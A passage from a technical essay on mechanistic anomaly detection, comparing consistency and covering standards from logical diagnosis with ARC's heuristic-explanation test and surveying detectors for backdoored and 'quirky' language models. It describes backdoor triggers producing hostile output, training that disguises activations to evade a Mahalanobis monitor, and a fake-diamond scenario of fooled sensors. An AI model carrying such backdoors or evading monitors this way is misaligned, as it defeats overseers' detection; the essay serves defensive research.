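The starting point can also matter in another of ARC's test problems, where a program turns 10,000 bits into an image and a network detects squares near the center. Usually the detector fires because the bits specify a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. The usual explanation covers this coincidence if it can start from the four edges in the image, but not if it has to start from the instruction to draw a square. The detector may respond to the edges in the same way in both cases, so we can't use a definition of diagnosis to choose the starting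 point. We have to decide whether we care about how the image arose or only about how the network recognizes squares.

### One explanation or all of them

Suppose the trusted data for the toy network isn't perfectly clean. Of 10,000 trusted cases with y = 1, a alone is responsible for 9,996 and b alone for the other 4. A complete explanation then contains a rule for each input.

Abductive diagnosis would not flag a new input with a = 0 and b = 1, because it requires only one acceptable explanation and "b makes y 1" is enough. ARC's algorithm does flag this input. With ε = 0.001, the rule for a alone is a plausibly good sub-explanation, because it accounts for 0.9996 of the behavior. That rule accounts for none of the behavior on the new input, so the lowest score is 0 and the algorithm flags it.

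Poole makes a similar distinction between explaining and predicting. To explain an observation, he needs only one consistent set of hypotheses that implies it. To predict, he uses only what follows from every maximal consistent set. For a normal battery, we can explain a reading of 1.403 volts by assuming exactly that voltage, but we can predict only the range from 1.2 to 1.6.

ARC's score is therefore a graded form of covering that every plausibly good sub-explanation has to pass, because nobody knows which mechanisms are bad. This requirement makes it closer to Poole's prediction than to abductive diagnosis. ARC also finds the explanation from the trusted data before applying it to the new input, whereas in abduction we choose assumptions to fit the observation.

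The score differs from logical covering in some ways. An abductive diagnosis must be consistent, but ARC's test with two sensors allows a sub-explanation that includes each reading but not both together. In ordinary logic, assumptions that imply each reading also imply both, so no logical version of covering could separate the two cases.

In logic, adding a rule never removes a conclusion, so to find out whether every plausibly good sub-explanation covers an output, we would need to check only the smallest ones. With estimates, checking the smallest ones is not enough. If one activation raises y and another lowers it, adding the second to a sub-explanation may reduce the estimate of y, so a larger sub-explanation may have the lowest score.

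The score may not even be a proper share. For a circuit that outputs 0 or 1, we would like every estimate to lie between 0 and 1, to be linear (the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates), and to respect any proof about a quantity's range. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can meet all three requirements unless P = PP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. A polynomial-time estimator that is linear and respects proofs may therefore credit an explanation with more than the whole behavior, or with a negative share of it.

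### Does presumed independence act as a closure?

The rule "a makes y 1" doesn't determine y when a is 0. A heuristic estimator has to return a number even when its explanation contains nothing about b. If that number is close to 0, leaving b out has nearly the same effect as adding the closure "only a makes y 1".

Neyman gives an example in which it does. A circuit takes three positive integers, u, v and w, and outputs 1 if the larger of u and v equals the larger of v and w. This happens when v is at least as large as the other two, which is true for about a third of random inputs. It also happens when u = w, which is very rare.

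For the input (3, 7, 5), both of the larger numbers are 7, and the circuit outputs 1 for the usual reason, which is that v is the largest input. For (9, 4, 9), both are 9, and it outputs 1 for the rare reason that u = w. Suppose the explanation is a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever v is at least as large as u and w. Neyman suggests that a good estimator should return 1 for the first input and a number close to 0 for the second, because the proof doesn't cover the case where u = w. If the integers range up to a million and the estimator treats u and w as independent, the chance that they are equal is one in a million.

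But the estimate is low only because equal numbers are rare. We can write the output of the toy network as

y = a + b − ab.

Suppose the explanation treats b as independent of a, with an average of m. When a is 1, the estimate of y is 1 + m − m, which is 1. When a is 0, the estimate is m. On the clean trusted data m is 0, so the estimate agrees with the closure. If the estimator had no information about b and gave 0 and 1 equal probability, m would be 0.5. The explanation would then receive half the credit for an output that b produced alone.

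A closure excludes causes that are not on the list, while a presumption of independence gives them their average effect. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. The true sum is 78, but with no other information the estimate is 90, because each digit averages 4.5. If we learn that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 90.5. A closure that counted only the known digits would give 5.

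For a neural network, whether the default estimate is already correct depends on the behavior. The same paper proposes that an estimator with no arguments should treat the network as if its weights were random. Such a network performs badly, so good performance needs an explanation, and leaving out the mechanism responsible makes the estimate worse. But a random network would also almost never output a particular password. If the behavior to be explained is that the network keeps the password secret, the default estimate is already correct, and the test would pass a new input whatever the reason for the secrecy.

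A newly discovered cause also affects the two differently. Once we learn that u = w makes the circuit output 1, a closure that allows only a large v as a cause is false, and we have to remove it. An argument about u = w overrides the presumption of independence without our having to retract the earlier proof. In this respect the presumption resembles negation as failure, which treats a statement as false only while nobody can derive it.

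For detecting anomalies, however, an argument about the new cause is exactly what the estimator must not receive. Let L(x\*) be the network's loss on the new input, a number that is low when it performs well. Let Π be the set of arguments that explain its low average loss on the training data. ARC compares the actual loss with the estimate

G(L(x\*) | Π),

where G is the estimator. If the actual loss is low and the estimate is high, the input is an anomaly.

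The paper also gives the estimator the *computational trace*, the values that the network computes on x\*, in two other applications: predicting the output of a slower network that we trust more, and estimating how likely the output is to be catastrophic. In the toy network, an estimator given b = 1 and the rule for combining a and b would return y = 1, and the anomaly would disappear. Checking premises therefore must not include recalculating the output. The explanation must specify which activations to check, and the estimator must not draw further conclusions from the rest.

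Presuming independence also doesn't make the consistency standard strict enough. If an output is either 0 or 1, we can read an estimate between them as a probability. Consistency with an output of 1 then requires only a probability above 0, while covering requires a probability of 1. The one-in-a-million estimate for (9, 4, 9) passes the consistency test, whereas the closure would rule the output out. ARC's test flags the input because it measures how much of the output the explanation accounts for.

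### What the test should have to cover

Strict covering would be unusable for most networks because it would flag nearly everything. An explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the variance in a network's outputs will rarely imply the exact output on any particular input, just as a plan to get food doesn't entail a trip to the A&P. A consistency test allows such gaps, so we can use an explanation of only part of the behavior. Without a closure, it also doesn't flag an honest defense merely for being new.

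The argument for requiring an explanation to cover a behavior, and not just be consistent with it, is that an explanation can be consistent by leaving things out. An explanation derived from trusted data doesn't describe a mechanism that never operated on that data, so without a closure the mechanism can't contradict it. A consistency test would therefore pass exactly the cases it is supposed to catch. For example, "Some inputs make y 1" would pass for every input with y = 1 but explain none of them.

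*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether an output arises from normal mechanisms "consistent with" the trusted data or from anomalous mechanisms absent from it. Reading "consistent" as logical consistency makes little sense here, because a mechanism can be absent from the data without contradicting it. To separate the two kinds of mechanism, we have to ask whether the mechanisms found in the trusted data account for the output, which is closer to covering.

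A graded form of covering, with its premises checked against the activations, therefore fits the purpose best. We must still choose which observations have to follow from the explanation, a set Console and Torasso call OBS+. They recommend requiring covering only where the model includes all possible causes. Following this advice in ARC's test would leave OBS+ empty, because we can never be sure that trusted data contains every mechanism. The test would then reduce to a consistency check.

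But the guideline is meant to help a technician find the true diagnosis, which they may miss by requiring an incomplete model to cover every observation. In ARC's test, we want to see when the explanation fails to cover the output, since that suggests it is missing a cause. We should therefore put an observation in OBS+ if a new cause of it would worry us, even if we know our list of causes is incomplete.

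For the vault, this means that the camera images should follow from the usual explanation, given where the diamond is. The diamond's presence only needs to be consistent with that explanation, so a new defense can pass. ARC's two-sensor test similarly allows any reason for the diamond to be there but only the usual reason for the sensors to agree.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* outlines another approach that combines the two standards. It would train a statistical model of a network's activations and score it on whether the models of consecutive layers are consistent with each other and on how well they explain the behavior. Consistency here is a condition on the explanation itself, as it is in abductive diagnosis. Scoring how well the models explain the behavior would still require deciding which parts of the behavior matter.

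To treat the diamond's presence separately from the camera images, we also have to find the activation that represents it. But anyone who could find that activation could read it to learn whether the diamond was there, and would not need the test. The two-sensor proposal is meant to avoid this problem by picking out the diamond indirectly, as the usual common cause of the camera and pressure plate readings.

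## What existing methods check in trained networks

Most working detectors use something computed from trusted data, such as the usual range of the activations, rather than an explanation of how the network produces its behavior, which is harder to compute. To test a detector, researchers usually train a network to behave in two different ways, so they know which inputs should count as anomalous.

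### Activations in their usual range

The simplest detectors record a network's activations on trusted inputs and flag a new input if its activations are too far from these. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Let h be the list of activations on the new input, μ their average on trusted data, and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances there. The distance is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

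With only one activation, this is the number of standard deviations between the new value and the average.

This resembles a consistency check. The profile amounts to a claim that the activations stay within a certain region, and the detector flags inputs that contradict the claim. The profile doesn't have to imply anything about the output. In the toy network that outputs 1 if a or b is 1, b was always 0 on trusted data, so a profile that includes b would flag every input with b = 1, as it would even in a network that ignores b. In effect, the profile is a closure for every activation at once, so it can catch new mechanisms but may also flag inputs that are new but harmless.

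EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" language models. The group trained these models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. A prompt might ask whether Bob thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The detector received only Alice's questions in advance and had to flag Bob's. In the first version of the experiment, the average AUROC was 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But a detector could have done well just by picking up which name was in the prompt.

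Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to flag use of the faulty rule without flagging new names or harder questions.

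Besides activations, they tried features from *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if part of the network produced, say, its average output instead of its actual one. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on trusted data. This is close to a literal closure, because it treats the trusted list of features as complete.

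The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The best detectors that judged one input at a time averaged 0.85 and 0.76. The best detectors that could examine all the unlabeled test questions together averaged 0.94 and 0.79. Results varied widely between tasks. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average over detectors and the second is the best result.

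| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96; best 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97; best 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91; best 0.99 | 0.49; best 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80; best 0.95 | 0.52; best 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74; best 0.96 | 0.53; best 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49; best 0.76 | 0.53; best 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52; best 0.64 | 0.42; best 0.57 |

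No detector worked for every model and task. Some of the low scores on Llama came from the model rather than the detectors, because it had not learned to treat Bob differently from Alice on the test questions about hemispheres, sentence pairs and science. It had learned to do so for population and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test, so Alice's correct answers in the test looked unusual too, as an honest but new defense of the diamond would.

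EleutherAI's plots for Mistral on the population task show both kinds of novelty. Halfway through the network, Alice's questions separate from Bob's along one direction, and the trusted easy questions separate from Alice's hard ones along another. Distance from the trusted average combines both differences, although only one concerns the faulty rule.

The detectors also worked on questions where Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on the others. These questions are the part of the experiment most like the diamond and the fake, since the output alone can't distinguish the two cases. But the detectors may have been responding to which character the prompt named, not how the model computed the answer. Johnston and colleagues found that detection generally worked best where Alice's and Bob's activations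 were far apart relative to their spread. Across tasks and layers, the results of the feature-counting and Mahalanobis detectors had a correlation of 0.99, so the two apparently detected much the same difference.

Attribution patching comes a little closer to covering because it estimates what each part contributes to the answer, but the scoring rule still only checks whether these contributions are typical. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently outperformed detectors that used only activations.

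### Outputs that depend on the same weights

An attacker can defeat an activation profile by training the network to keep its activations in their usual range. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore look at how the network's outputs depend on its weights. They make many small changes to the weights and record the network's loss on each input after each change. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should harm the network's performance on both, so their losses should rise and fall together.

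Let ŷ be the network's original answer on the new input x\*, and let ℓ(x\*, ŷ; w) be the loss for that answer when the weights are w. For a trusted input z, let ℓ(z; w) be the corresponding loss. The basic score is the average, over all trusted inputs, of the correlation

Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x\*, ŷ; w)].

A low score means the trusted inputs don't account for the answer, so the detector flags x\*. The loss uses the network's own answer because the correct one may be unknown and the aim is to attribute the answer the network gave.

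As a simplified example, suppose the loss depends on one weight when only a is active and on another when only b is active. If we change the two weights independently and by similar amounts, the two losses have a correlation of 0. When both a and b are active, the loss might depend on the sum of the two weights. Its correlation with the a-only loss would then be 1/√2, or about 0.71. This method is closer to covering than an activation profile is, because the detector looks for a positive link to trusted behavior. But it still measures similarity, and the trusted inputs don't imply the output.

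On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of backdoor on four datasets. They used a rating that rewards blocking the attack and penalizes lost accuracy on clean images:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

Doing nothing gives a rating of 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version that judged one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. A version that could compare all the test images with each other reached 0.97. When only 0.1% carried the trigger, the advantage shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. These figures use the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, and finding that threshold requires labeled anomalies.

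They also trained backdoors into the language model Gemma 2 2B. One backdoor made the model respond to a special tag with a fixed hostile sentence. Another produced the same sentence whenever a short biography indicated the user was a software engineer. A third used the same tag as the first, but its training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector could recognize. The table gives the AUROC at the end of training.

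| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based detectors | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The evaluation includes only triggered prompts that produced the hostile sentence and normal prompts that didn't, so a filter that searched for the sentence would also score 1. The experiment shows that the method still works despite an attempt to disguise the activations, but nobody trained a backdoor to evade the correlation score itself.

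A test on one of EleutherAI's quirky tasks is more relevant to ARC's question. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. The model answers only "true" or "false" for both characters. The version that compares all test inputs separated the characters perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and activation-based detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition in the harder setup.

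Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect normal performance, since it would otherwise damage that performance and get caught. They checked this in a small digit classifier by ranking the directions in which the weights can change by how much they matter to trusted inputs. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity on clean images, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% on backdoored images. This argument fits an added backdoor better than the fake diamond. A network that simulates physics may use the same weights to work out how light reflects from real and fake diamonds. The losses on the two could then move together even though the usual reason for the image is gone in the fake case.

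The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. The paper therefore suggests using it to confirm what a faster detector has flagged.

### Looking for an explanation that fails

With correlations, a new input may pass because it resembles a few bad inputs in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding images with the attacker's trigger to that set. When these images made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of the averaging version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Another version averages within each class of image and keeps the highest result. Its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, perhaps because bad examples concentrated in one class have more effect on that class's average.

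Erik Jenner and his collaborators proposed a stricter approach in a post on experimental work in this field. Several explanations may account for the behavior on trusted data, and some will be unsuitable for detecting anomalies. They suggest searching for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flagging the input if the search succeeds. ARC's ε algorithm uses the same idea, but their search could also use cruder substitutes for explanations. They cite ASSET, a defense against backdoors, as an example.

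The set of candidates must be limited, as in ARC's algorithm, or the search would flag nearly every input. We also need to decide what counts as an explanation, and Jenner notes that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism.

A reader of the post suggested a test that would keep the output fixed. Experimenters would ask a language model for 78 + 92, once normally and once with a string of text optimized to make it answer 170 to any arithmetic problem, and both prompts should produce 170. Someone agreed in a reply that the string seems to create a different reason for the answer, since the answer no longer varies with the numbers. But because 170 is also the correct answer, it is hard to know how far the string is responsible. This could be another case of preemption, and experimenters would have to understand the network's calculation before they could label it.

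### Input features that entail the output

Some researchers do require strict entailment, but from the input features. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives the definition. Let φ be a classifier that outputs y on the input x. An *abductive explanation* is a set H of features such that

φ(x′) = y for every input x′ that agrees with x on H,

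and no smaller set within H has this property. In the terms of diagnosis, the whole classifier is the model, the feature values in H are the assumptions, and the output is the observation. The assumptions are always consistent with the model because the actual input has those values.

Suppose a lender's classifier approves anyone with both a high income and low debt, and anyone who uses a certain phrase in the application. For an applicant with all three features, the approval has two abductive explanations, {high income, low debt} and {phrase}. High income alone doesn't guarantee approval, and {high income, phrase} isn't minimal.

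*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes a common way to find an explanation. The method starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, removing each one if the rest still guarantee the output. Trying to remove the phrase first leaves {high income, low debt}, while trying income and then debt first leaves {phrase}. As *Slice and Explain* (2026) points out, one input may have several such explanations, so a user who sees only one may never learn about the phrase.

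*FAME* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold only for inputs in a region around the actual one. This can shorten an explanation. For an applicant with a low income, low debt and no phrase, the explanation of the rejection is {low income, no phrase}. If we consider only applications without the phrase, the explanation is just {low income}. Restricting the inputs has the same effect as a closure, since it rules out the other route to approval by assumption.

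The guarantee is hard to check in practice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and large networks are especially hard. It reduces the work by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network produces a set of outputs that always contains the original network's output. If every output in the set gives the same classification, the features are sufficient for the original network too. This is Theseider Dupré's inclusion test applied to a simplified model. If only some of the outputs give that classification, the test is inconclusive.

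Even an exact answer wouldn't identify the mechanism, because abductive explanations are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. Two networks whose outputs match on every input have the same abductive explanations, however they work inside. Suppose the phrase also switches off the part of the lender's network that checks income and debt. The outputs don't change, so {high income, low debt} still explains the approval of the applicant who used the phrase, although that part of the network did nothing.

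### Starting from a known mechanism

Entailment can also start from the network's components. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behavior while the rest stays at fixed values. They use a verification program to prove that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, whereas researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs.

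Proving that a circuit is sufficient doesn't prove that it is the only sufficient one. In one example, a network combines six components by exclusive-or, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first component copies the input x₂, the second copies x₁, and the fourth computes the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. The other three are chosen so that the whole network outputs x₂. The first component alone reproduces this output, and so do the second and fourth together. Neither circuit would still work if we removed a component from it. If a new input disturbed only the first component, the first circuit would fail and the second would still work, so the verdict would depend on which one we had chosen.

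Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, come closest to checking a known mechanism on new inputs. They start from a simple causal account of how a model solves a task and locate its intermediate steps in the activations. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds, which depends on two comparisons. For a new input, they copy the value of an intermediate step into the model's runs on earlier examples, then check how strongly the model gives the same answer it gave on the new input.

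If V is the intermediate value, Y the answer and B everything in the activations apart from V, they estimate

P(Y | V) = the average over B of P(Y | V, B).

This is a graded form of covering with a checked premise. These methods read V from the activations and test whether the answer follows from it when the background changes. In the toy network, with a as the intermediate value, the anomalous input gives a = 0 and an output of 1. Copying a = 0 into a trusted run, where b is also 0, gives an output of 0, so the check correctly fails. In the second toy network, b = 1 switches off the path from a through h. When a and b are both 1, copying h = 0 into a trusted run exposes the preemption, but copying a = 1 does not.

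Huang and colleagues used the method to predict whether a model's answers would be correct after changes such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Over five tasks, it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But the evaluation counts a correct answer as correct even if the model reached it by an unusual mechanism, so a detector that flagged such an answer would score lower. For some tasks, only part of the mechanism is known.

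None of these experiments applies both consistency and covering to a full mechanistic explanation, so none tests the two standards directly. A direct test would need a network whose mechanisms researchers fully understand, and new inputs on which different mechanisms produce the same output. The toy networks meet these conditions, but they are too small to show how either standard applies to an explanation that leaves part of the behavior undetermined.
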